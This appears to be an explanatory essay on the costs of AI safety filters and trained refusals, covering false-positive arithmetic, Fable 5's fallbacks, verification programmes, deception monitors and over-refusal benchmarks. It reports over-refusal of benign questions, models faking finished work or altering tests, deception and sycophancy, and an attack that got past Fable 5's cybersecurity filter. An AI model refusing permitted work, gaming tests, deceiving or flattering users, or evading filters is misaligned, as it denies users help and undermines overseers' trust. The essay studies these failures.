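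More systematic evidence comes from outside tests by Vals AI, in which Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. This is consistent with Anthropic's own description of the filters.

### Converting sessions to requests

On launch day, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Because the filters caught most requests about biology and chemistry, the low figure mainly reflects how few sessions touched the restricted subjects, and it doesn't measure how accurate the filters were on them. It also came from early data, so it may not describe how the wider public went on to use the model.

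A session usually contains several requests, so the share of sessions with a flag is higher than the share of requests flagged. If each session has n requests and the flags are independent, the flag rate F for requests satisfies

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

With 20 requests in a session, F is about 0.26%. That would be about 26,000 flags in 10 million requests, roughly five times as many as Anthropic's narrow weapons filter produced.

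The result depends on the length of a session, which Anthropic did not give, and on how the flags cluster.

| Requests per session | Flag rate if flags are independent | Flag rate if every request in an affected session is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5% |

The true rate probably lies between the last two columns, because someone who asks one biology question is likely to ask another. All the figures are upper limits, since Anthropic reported "less than" 5%.

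On Agents' Last Exam, the test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. If the filters flagged 0.26% of requests, a task would need about 168 requests to have a 35% chance of at least one flag. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference between the two rates, since the filters flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* adds that the system switched models partway through a task and recorded the change in a separate log rather than in the response. A company running automated tasks could miss the switch if its software read only the responses.

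### What the safety margin is for

Anthropic made the safety margin, the set of probably benign requests that it deliberately blocks, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A larger margin raises both t and f.

The right width for the margin depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a false block. By the break-even rule, if a harmful answer is 10,000 times as bad, the filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Even if the developer has set the margin correctly, nearly everyone the filter blocks at its edge will be innocent.

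The margin also protects against attacks on the filter. Many attacks unblock only one specific behaviour, and a wide margin makes that behaviour more likely to be harmless. A test of recall on ordinary harmful requests would not measure this benefit.

Anthropic says the method Amazon's researchers found in June was an attack of this minor kind, because it gave access only to routine defensive security work. In response, the company added a classifier before restoring access in July. The classifier flagged more routine coding requests, but the company did not say how many more. A defender of the classifier could argue that the margin is useful only if the developer repairs it after each breach.

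Two months later, Anthropic relaxed the rule. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that people could use the updated model to look for software vulnerabilities, but still not to develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, though in one case they had also obtained exploit code, which remained forbidden. The change suggests that the July classifier had prevented little harm by blocking searches for vulnerabilities.

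### How much harm the August update might miss

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter to allow more benign uses, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

People asking everyday questions, such as what a lab result or symptom means, benefited most. Healthcare professionals could also get more help with clinical work. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered Fable 5's fallback, so Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

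The 85% figure doesn't show how many harmful requests the new filter misses. In the earlier example, the filter blocked 100,000 biology requests, 500 of them harmful. An 85% reduction would leave 15,000 blocks, but the number of harmful requests among them could vary widely.

| Harmful requests still blocked | Benign requests still blocked | Harmful requests let through | False blocks avoided per harmful request let through |
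|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14,500 | 0 | No harmful requests let through |
| 400 | 14,600 | 100 | 849 |
| 75 | 14,925 | 425 | 199 |

In the first row, t stays at 100% while f within biology falls from 100% to about 15%, so t/f rises from 1 to almost 7. A better policy and retraining should bring this improvement. In the last row, the filter blocks only 15% of harmful biology requests and 15% of benign ones. It produces far fewer false flags, but it distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones no better than a filter that blocks 15% of biology requests at random.

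The second row could still be an improvement. Letting through 100 harmful requests to avoid 84,900 false blocks is worthwhile if a harmful answer is less than 849 times as bad as a false block. Anthropic would presumably reject that trade-off for a biological weapon, but it might accept it for a milder harm.

Anthropic reports checking that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. This makes the last row unlikely, but it doesn't distinguish between the first two rows. Anthropic also says the filter became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which would raise t/f. Its diagram shows the boundary moving so that more requests pass, a change that by itself would usually lower both t and f.

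In September, Anthropic instead described the 85% as a drop in how often the filter fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If that is accurate, total biology fallbacks may have fallen by less, because requests about professional research still triggered the filter. The two descriptions agree only if elementary questions made up nearly all the fallbacks in the August test.

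### Fewer blocks under looser rules

The 5.1 release in September also changed the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. It presented the drop as a reduction in false positives, but said part of it came from allowing searches for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's earlier diagram placed searching for vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that the filter was meant to block. Flags on those requests were therefore correct under the old rules, by the company's own definition, and some of the 60% came from changing the rules rather than from fewer mistakes. The change may still have been good, because defenders need to find vulnerabilities before they can fix them.

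In November, Anthropic released another update, Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If only these two kinds were counted, the overall fall of 55% implies that cybersecurity made up roughly three-quarters of blocks under Fable 5.1.

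Biology fallbacks have fallen by about 91% since launch, according to a rough estimate that combines the August and November figures. For every 1,000 in June, there would be 150 after the August update and 90 with Fable 5.2. The estimate assumes that the August figure covers all biology fallbacks and that people asked similar questions throughout.

Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, so a larger share of the blocked requests probably now comes from professional biologists. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, but Help Net Security reports no recall figure that would let outsiders check whether the filters now miss more harmful requests.

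### A hidden filter that became visible

The hidden safeguard that weakened Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models also relied on a filter, which looked for requests about topics such as the infrastructure used to train them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's later explanation for hiding this filter. People can probe a visible filter by changing a request until it passes, so the developer has to spend time making it robust. If the filter is hidden, people don't know when they have triggered it. Anthropic said it could therefore aim the hidden filter more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

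Critics objected to the secrecy and to the restriction itself. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, as calling it "appalling" that he could lose access to leading models in this way. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the filter would make the model less helpful with AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour.

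Within two days of the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the filter visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, as they did for biology and cybersecurity. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filter. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred that Anthropic drop the restriction.

Making the filter visible raises f but lowers C, the average harm from each false block. A researcher who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately poor may spend days acting on it, while one who sees a notice can switch to another model immediately. If the false positive rate tripled, the visible filter would still do users less total harm as long as C fell by more than two-thirds. Users can also report the mistakes they see, which helps the developer correct them. With the hidden filter, users had to rely on Anthropic's word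 that false positives were rare.

By November, Anthropic was also limiting some of these abilities in the model itself. According to Help Net Security, while training Fable 5.2 it held back gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language model design. This method produces no false flags because no filter decides which requests to block. But it applies to everyone, so a cancer researcher who needs those skills gets the same weaker help as a rival AI company.

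### How much a fallback saves

OpenAI has also used fallbacks, rerouting suspected cybersecurity requests from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to an older model, GPT-5.2. A programmer whose request triggered the filter by mistake could keep working, though with a less capable model.

A fallback lowers C without changing which requests a filter flags, so precision stays the same. Anthropic's published test results show roughly how much users still lose. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, when Opus models completed the tasks that triggered its safeguards. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, scored 60.9%. On a scientific research test, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for the Mythos version. These scores are averages over all tasks, so the loss was larger on the tasks that triggered a fallback.

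How much a fallback helps blocked users also depends on which model takes over. By August, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5 as the fallback for biology, so users lost less with each biology block. A stronger fallback would also give an attacker more help, but Anthropic says Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological ability. In cybersecurity, the fallback was still Opus 4.8 in November, after two upgrades to Fable. Users may therefore have lost more with each block than at launch, even though blocks had become rarer.

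With GPT-5.4, OpenAI relied more on monitoring customers' use and acting against malicious accounts later. At first, monitoring disrupts an innocent user even less than a fallback does, because the user still gets the better model's answer. But an attacker gets that answer too, so each flag prevents less harm unless the company closes the account before the attacker has learned enough.

### Letting verified users through

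The June export controls on Fable 5 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. Similarly, a developer that can't tell honest biologists from malicious ones may block both.

Rewriting a filter's rules helps only if the text of a request shows whether the request is dangerous. A vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon may ask the same question in the same words. Verified access gives the developer information about the person asking, such as their employer and the purpose of their work.

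OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber for vetted security users. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Members of the biology programme get Anthropic's Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research, while its other safeguards stay in place. OpenAI also gives some vetted life-science institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects.

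These programmes divide users into groups with different base rates. Suppose that people make 10,000 dual-use biology requests, 10 of which are malicious. The filter can't distinguish these from the rest, so it blocks all 10,000. The developer then starts a programme whose members make 8,000 of the requests, including one from a malicious user who got through the checks.

| Group | Requests | Malicious requests | Base rate | Honest requests blocked |
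|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,990 |
| Verified users | 8,000 | 1 | 1 in 8,000 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 2,000 | 9 | 1 in 222 | 1,991 |

With the programme, the filter blocks about 80% fewer honest requests and still blocks nine of the ten malicious ones. The remaining blocks are also easier to justify, because the base rate among unverified users is more than four times as high as before.

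In this example, verification is worthwhile if the one malicious answer does less than about 8,000 times as much harm as blocking one honest researcher's request. A potential catastrophe might exceed that limit, and the developer would then need stricter checks. Stricter checks would also turn away more honest applicants, whose requests the filter would continue to block.

A developer can also restrict the task instead of the user. Anthropic lets business customers outside its cybersecurity programme use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, according to Help Net Security. Claude Security scans code for vulnerabilities and, according to Anthropic, suggests repairs for people to review. Customers get some of the model's defensive ability without open-ended access to its other hacking skills.

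### What verification costs

Researchers had to wait for verified access. At the June launch, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers could join a programme in the coming weeks. By August it had enrolled the first participants, but it said that other researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to its Opus models. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, it had not yet opened enrolment to scientists generally, and only a set of US organisations could use the model. By 9 November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

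Some legitimate users are unlikely to qualify or apply. OpenAI limits its life-science programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. Before granting access, it considers their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the model. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. A large drug company can assign staff to an application, but a student with two toxicology questions a year would probably accept the fallback rather than apply.

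Users may also have to give up some privacy. Anthropic required every business customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, even if the filters never flagged them, so a count of false flags doesn't include this loss of privacy. It said the data would help it detect complex attacks and reduce false positives. The company later developed a system that runs safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, and Help Net Security reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe were testing it in November. Until the system is widely available, eligible customers can use the models without the 30-day retention.

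Verification may be least effective against the well-resourced groups that led Anthropic to broaden its biology filters. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state could set up a plausible laboratory or steal a verified researcher's account, and looser safeguards make such an account more useful to it. Anthropic also checks for patterns of misuse across many requests, which could reveal an impostor whose individual questions look like ordinary research.

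## Whether changing the model's dispositions avoids the arithmetic

Verification helps because it gives the developer information about the user that the request doesn't contain, whereas training gives the model no such information. If the aim is to refuse malicious users and help everyone else, a trained model has the same difficulty telling them apart as a filter does. Training has a clearer advantage when the problem is the model's own behavior.

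### Refusal as classification

A model that refuses some requests and answers others is a classifier, so it has its own true positive rate (t) and false positive rate (f). If these match the filter's rates in the running example (95% and 1%), the model wrongly refuses 99,990 requests, as the filter does.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, analyse refusals in this way. They gave 13 models requests already labelled safe or unsafe and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer attaches to a conversation. Some of the 72 prompts told the model to answer whenever it could, and others told it to put safety first or to ask about unclear requests. From t and f, the researchers calculated two numbers:

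d′ = z(t) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(t) + z(f)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower c means the model is more likely to refuse requests of either kind. With t at 95% and f at 1%, d′ is about 4.0 and c is about 0.34.

The models' d′ ranged from about 1.0 to 4.1, but the system prompts mainly changed c. When the researchers replaced vague instructions with explicit ones that also covered uncertain cases, the average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while the average d′ barely changed. For a model with those average values, t would rise from about 75% to 80%, and f from 4.6% to 5.8%.

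A model would need a d′ of about 5.4 to refuse 95% of harmful requests in the running example and be right in half of its refusals. None of the 13 models came close, though the comparison is harsh because many of the safe requests were written to look dangerous. The scores of the three most advanced models are rough, since the researchers tested each on at most 30 requests.

### The limit on any sorting rule

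Suppose the 10 million requests in the running example come in three kinds of wording. The counts are invented.

| Wording | Harmful requests | Benign requests | Benign requests per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 600 | 10,000 | about 17 |
| Ambiguous | 300 | 190,000 | about 630 |
| Ordinary | 100 | 9,799,000 | about 98,000 |

A system that sees only the wording should refuse the openly harmful requests first, because that causes the fewest wrong refusals per harmful request stopped. This gives a t of 60% and an f of 0.1%. If the developer wants to stop more harm, the system should refuse the ambiguous requests next, which raises t to 90% and f to 2%. Any other order causes more wrong refusals for the same number of harmful requests stopped. For example, refusing half of the openly harmful requests and all of the ambiguous ones would also stop 600 harmful requests, but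 it would wrongly refuse 195,000 people instead of 10,000.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma generalises this. A request's likelihood ratio is how many times more common its text is among harmful requests than among benign ones. For any false positive rate a developer will accept, the best rule refuses the requests with the highest ratios until it reaches that rate. Plotting the best possible t for each f gives a curve, and any rule that uses the same information falls on or below it.

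Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the lemma to guards that check the actions of AI agents, models that use tools to send emails or move money. Ray concludes that no rule using the same information can beat the curve, even if it combines several judges. The lemma holds regardless of how a rule works inside, so the same limit should apply to a trained model's refusals. Ray does not report this last result, which is an inference from the mathematics.

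### A nurse and a poisoner

Suppose 10,000 nurses and one poisoner ask, in exactly the same words, how much of a common medicine would be fatal. A system that has only the text must be equally likely to refuse each of them, so t and f are equal. Both are 100% if it refuses everyone, zero if it answers everyone, and 50% if it refuses half at random. The likelihood ratio of the text is 1, so a refusal is no evidence of whether the sender is a nurse or the poisoner.

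Better training can't help the model tell the nurses from the poisoner, because nothing in their requests distinguishes them. The developer can only choose between refusing 10,000 nurses and helping one poisoner. By the break-even rule, refusing is worthwhile if stopping the poisoner prevents more than 10,000 times as much harm as refusing one nurse causes.

More information can help a judge that is capable enough to use it, as one of Ray's experiments illustrates. Ray made 123 pairs of cases in which an agent was about to take the same action on the same instruction. The instruction came from the user in one case and from an untrusted outside source in the other. A judge that saw only the action and the instruction could do no better than guess which was unauthorised. When Ray also showed judges the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as more suspicious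 in 96.7% of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion still did no better than chance.

### What a model may know that a filter doesn't

A model often has more information than a simple filter. A hospital that builds a service on the model can say in the system prompt that its users are clinicians. Anthropic also gives its model Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity, which often contain context that Claude lacks by default. Earlier messages may make a user's purpose clearer. A large model may also judge the same text better than a small filter, which would bring it closer to the curve.

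These advantages depend on how the developer builds the system. A developer can give a filter the same context, and Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 already check stored memory and attached files. The developer can also use a large model as the filter, though that costs more to run.

A model can also ask the user a question, which a filter that only passes or blocks can't do. Suppose the model asks everyone in the earlier example about their work and answers those who give a convincing account. If 90% of nurses and 20% of poisoners do, the model refuses 10% of nurses and 80% of poisoners. It then wrongly refuses an average of 1,250 nurses for each poisoner it stops, instead of 10,000. The improvement comes from the new information in the replies, and it shrinks as poisoners learn what to say.

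Gupta and Tanwisuth found that models asked for more information in 47% of responses when system prompts told them to clarify unclear requests, compared with 32% under the other prompts. The clarifying prompts did not raise d′, but the study counted a question as a non-refusal, so it doesn't measure how much the user's reply would have helped.

The lemma also covers only a single decision. Ray describes two imaginary agents that behave identically without a guard. After the guard blocks a forbidden action, one agent stops safely and the other attempts a new forbidden action. The guard is equally accurate in both cases but intervenes more often with the second agent. Training an agent to stop after a block could therefore reduce how often the guard intervenes, without making the guard more accurate.

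### When the fault is the model's own

Some AI models claim to have finished work they never did, or alter a test so that faulty code passes. Honest users don't want this behaviour, and it isn't caused by a user's malicious intent. A developer can therefore try to remove it for everyone without working out which users are malicious.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, supports working on dispositions. It attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe or insufficiently beneficial models to causes that include harmful values and limited knowledge. Filtering users' requests would not remove either cause. But a well-behaved model could still help a poisoner whose request reads like a nurse's, and the claim doesn't show how to prevent that.

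OpenAI tried to train its GPT-5 reasoning model not to deceive users. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example because a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't do them. OpenAI then used a monitor to check for deception in the reasoning that models write before they answer, in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% from the new one. On a separate internal test set, the monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall.

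OpenAI used the monitor to measure deception, but the figures also allow a comparison with blocking. The table assumes that there are 10 million responses, that the monitor's precision in testing holds for o3's real responses, and that its t and f are the same for both models.

| System | Deceptive answers that reach users | Honest answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| o3, no filter | 463,000 | 0 |
| o3, flagged answers blocked | 74,000 | 91,000 |
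| GPT-5 reasoning model, no filter | 138,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5 reasoning model, flagged answers blocked | 22,000 | 94,000 |

On these assumptions, the newer model gives about 325,000 fewer deceptive answers than o3, without a filter blocking any honest ones. Blocking o3's flagged answers would stop more deception but also block 91,000 honest answers. The comparison treats the whole difference between the models as an effect of training, although they also differ in other ways.

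Training still requires someone to sort good conduct from bad. A grader that mistakes honest answers for deception, or rewards giving up on solvable tasks, could make the model less useful to everyone. The distinction can also be unclear. In one category, OpenAI's monitor flagged the new model more often than o3 because the new model left out sources that its instructions required, but many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite. The developer can at least correct a grader's mistakes before release, whereas a filter's mistakes affect people who are waiting for an answer.

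### Partial answers

Training like GPT-5's encourages a model to help with the safe part of a dual-use request instead of answering in full or refusing. Yuan and colleagues penalise unsafe answers in proportion to their severity.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the model's existing boundary between answering and refusing but steering the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives. The model's false positive rate should therefore stay about the same, but each wrong refusal does the user less harm.

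Partial answers change the break-even calculation. Suppose a partial answer gives each of the 10,000 nurses 70% of the value of a full one and averts 90% of the harm the poisoner would do. Let C be the value a nurse loses when refused and H the harm averted by refusing the poisoner. Giving everyone a partial answer then deprives the nurses of 3,000C in total and averts 0.9H.

| Harm relative to cost (H/C) | Best choice without partial answers | Best choice with them |
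|---|---|---|
| Below 3,333 | Answer | Answer |
| 3,333 to 10,000 | Answer | Partial answer |
| 10,000 to 70,000 | Refuse | Partial answer |
| Above 70,000 | Refuse | Refuse |

In the second row, the poisoner gets less help than before, and in the third row, the nurses get more. Partial answers can therefore make both kinds of error less harmful without the model having to distinguish the poisoner from the nurses.

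The benefit of a partial answer depends on whether the safe part is the part that honest users need. If a nurse needs the exact dose, leaving it out might remove 90% of the answer's value along with 90% of the harm. A partial answer would then never be better than both answering in full and refusing. A fallback can similarly soften a filter's errors.

### Removing the knowledge

A developer could leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, or train the model until it can no longer produce that material. The model then doesn't have to judge whether each request is harmful, so it can't flag an innocent user by mistake, and a malicious user can't get the material by rewording a request.

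Removing the knowledge also harms everyone with a legitimate use for it. For requests that depend on it, t and f are both 100%. In the earlier verification example, 10 of the 10,000 dual-use biology requests were malicious. Removing the knowledge would block the other 9,990 as well, so it would be worthwhile only if answering a malicious request did more than 999 times as much harm as failing to answer an honest one.

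The developer could no longer restore access for trusted researchers, who made 8,000 of those requests, by verifying them, unless it kept a second model with the knowledge intact. Removal may also weaken the model on related subjects. If removing knowledge about dangerous viruses made the model worse at explaining vaccines, people who had never asked a dual-use question would get worse answers too. A filter can be equally broad, but the developer can narrow it without teaching the model anything again.

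### Failures too rare to test for

A developer can directly penalise only the faults that appear during training. If a fault occurs in 1 response in a million and the developer trains the model on 100,000 responses, there is about a 90% chance that the fault never appears. Training against similar faults may still reduce it, but the developer would need a very large test to find out whether it did.

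To see how large, suppose each response has a chance p of showing the fault, independently of the others. The chance that n responses in a row show no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the developer needs enough trials that a clean run would have at most a 5% chance if the rate were p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). The top is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses, and about 3 million to show that it occurs in fewer than 1 in a million.

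These numbers assume that the test resembles real use and that the grader catches every failure. With a grader that caught 84% of failures, like OpenAI's deception monitor, the last figure would rise to about 3.6 million. A service that handled 10 million requests a day could still have nearly 10 failures a day after passing such a test.

Filters also need rare examples to set their thresholds. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them forbidden, using half of the data at a time to set each judge's threshold. When Ray required a guarantee that the judges would miss no more than 5% of forbidden instructions on average, every judge had to block every instruction, because each half contained only about 17 forbidden instructions, too few to support the guarantee at any other threshold.

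The base-rate problem also returns when a developer monitors for a fault that training has made rare. In the table, t and f for OpenAI's monitor stay at the values assumed earlier, while the rate of deception is lower.

| Responses that are deceptive | Responses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 4.8% | 81% |
| 1.4% | 2.1% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

As the model improves, the monitor flags fewer responses, but a larger share of its flags are false. If the developer blocks the flagged responses, the arithmetic is the same as for a filter on users. If the developer only studies them, users lose nothing, but finding the remaining cases takes more work.

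### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it on a later attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most predictable response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random attempts per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

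Testing each request only once can rank models in the wrong order. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B on the first attempt, but to more after 1,000 attempts.

Making 10,000 attempts at every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a pattern to its internal activations that made harmful answers more likely. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version.

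Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. In 500 samples, the unsafe version produces about 50 harmful answers. Each is 1,000 times less likely from the original model, so it gets a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the developer would probably have seen no harmful answers.

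The pattern has to be strong enough to produce harmful answers, but if the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers with very large weights will dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore blended the two models' word probabilities and let the original model take over after the unsafe version wrote the opening words. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which are the model's own faults, when tested on 20 leading questions for each.

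A reliable estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar requests. When the researchers had another model rephrase the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

Angell and colleagues therefore also estimated the chance that at least one request in a large batch would be unusually risky. The calculation is the same as for a user's chance of at least one false flag. If 0.1% of requests are that risky, a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The researchers estimated these shares from 30% of the rephrased requests and predicted the worst risks in the other 70% fairly accurately. But both groups came from the same collection, and a developer has to predict risks among requests that real users haven't written yet.

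Importance sampling needs access to the model's internals and a judge that recognises harmful answers. It could also miss failures that the unsafe version of the model rarely produces. Angell and colleagues tested it mainly on requests with a measurable chance of producing a harmful answer, and left estimates for ordinary harmless requests to later work.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates a small probability in stages, as a product of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be the last of six stages, each reached 1 time in 10 from the stage before. The paper targets probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and reports that an existing method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

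Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt methods from statistical physics and chemistry to study rare outputs of language models. They observe that safety training makes undesirable answers less typical and pushes them towards the extremes of what a model produces. A developer that trains its model well may therefore need these methods more, because ordinary tests will find fewer of the remaining failures.

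### Finding and correcting a wrong disposition

A filter can record every flag, so the developer can count the flags, read a sample and let users appeal. A trained disposition leaves no such record. Users can see a refusal, but they may not notice that a partial answer left out something useful or that the developer removed the relevant knowledge.

Developers can look for these cases by having another model label the answers, but partial answers are hard to label. A person who checked 105 of the automatic labels in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study agreed with only 69% of them. Most of the disagreements involved answers that gave limited, safe help. So a developer could measure outright refusals fairly well and still have a poor estimate of how often its model is too cautious.

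A wrong disposition can also take longer to correct. In spring 2025, OpenAI found that a new version of its model GPT-4o was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew that version and changed the system prompt of the version still in use. OpenAI says system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does. It then trained its next models, released as GPT-5 in August, to be less sycophantic.

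Withdrawing a model version is quick, but it also removes that version's improvements. A developer can change a filter's threshold just as quickly without touching the model. Making the filter more accurate takes longer, and Anthropic needed about two months to retrain Fable 5's biology filter. But retraining a filter doesn't affect the model's other behaviour, while retraining the model may change answers unrelated to the fault.

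## What experiments show about the cost of training dispositions

Retraining a model to remove a fault can make it worse at unrelated tasks. Several experiments have measured both how much the fault decreased and how large this side effect was. In some, the trade-off improved, while in others the model only became more cautious with every request.

For refusals, d′ distinguishes these outcomes because it rises when a model gets better at separating harmful requests from benign ones and stays the same when the model only applies a stricter threshold. The text of a request limits how high d′ can go, but a model that reacts to single words is far below that limit.

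### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

In 2023, Meta's chat model Llama 2 refused to say where to buy a can of coke, because it treated the question as a request for illegal drugs. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that might cause the same mistake. Some contain words with a second, violent meaning, and others ask about crimes in video games or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers then changed a few words to produce 200 unsafe questions, for example by turning a question about killing a computer program into one about killing a person. Two people labelled each answer.

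The table shows outright refusals. The d′ values are calculated from the two rates.

| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 without it | 14% | 97.5% | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 3.5 |

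Removing Llama 2's system prompt, as Meta did after criticism, cut wrong refusals by almost two-thirds. But d′ hardly changed, so the model had mostly moved along its curve. GPT-4 had a better trade-off, refusing the same share of unsafe questions as Llama 2 without the prompt, with fewer than half as many wrong refusals. Mistral's safety prompt also raised d′, although the 0.8% in its row comes from only two refusals.

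Röttger and colleagues think the models had learned to react to particular words, perhaps because words like "killing" had appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training. Llama 2 with its original prompt refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a game or a film, often even though it recognised the context.

The overall rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users were refused. Of GPT-4's 16 outright refusals, 13 were on questions about fictional characters' private details, which few people ask. Llama 2 with its original prompt refused 28% of the questions containing words with two meanings, which do come up in everyday use.

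### Safety and over-refusal across 32 models

XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B, a later Meta model, answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions properly. They built a larger test by having a lightly restricted model write harmful requests and then rewrite them as safe ones that might still provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. This produced 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The researchers also kept 600 toxic prompts, which a model should refuse.

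Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often they refused toxic prompts and how often they refused safe ones. Ranking the models by either rate therefore gives almost the same order. They conclude that for most models, greater safety comes with more refusals of safe prompts.

The correlation doesn't show that every model lies on the same curve. Suppose one model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of safe ones, and another refuses 95% and 11%. The second ranks higher on both measures, as the correlation would predict, but it also distinguishes toxic prompts from safe ones better, with a d′ of 2.9 compared with 2.6. The correlation can therefore be high even when some models are better at this than others.

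Refusals of the hard safe prompts changed greatly between versions of the same family.

| Family | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.4% (first 2023 version) | 12.7% (2024 version) |
| Llama 70B | 96.0% (Llama 2) | 3.0% (Llama 3.1) |
| Claude | 91.0% (Claude 3 Opus) | 43.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Gemini Pro | 9.7% (1.0) | 88.0% (1.5) |

Some of these changes reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered more safe prompts than its predecessor but refused only 62% of the toxic ones. Gemini became much safer but refused far more safe prompts. GPT-4 did better than either, because it refused about as few safe prompts as the 2024 GPT-3.5 Turbo and many more toxic ones.

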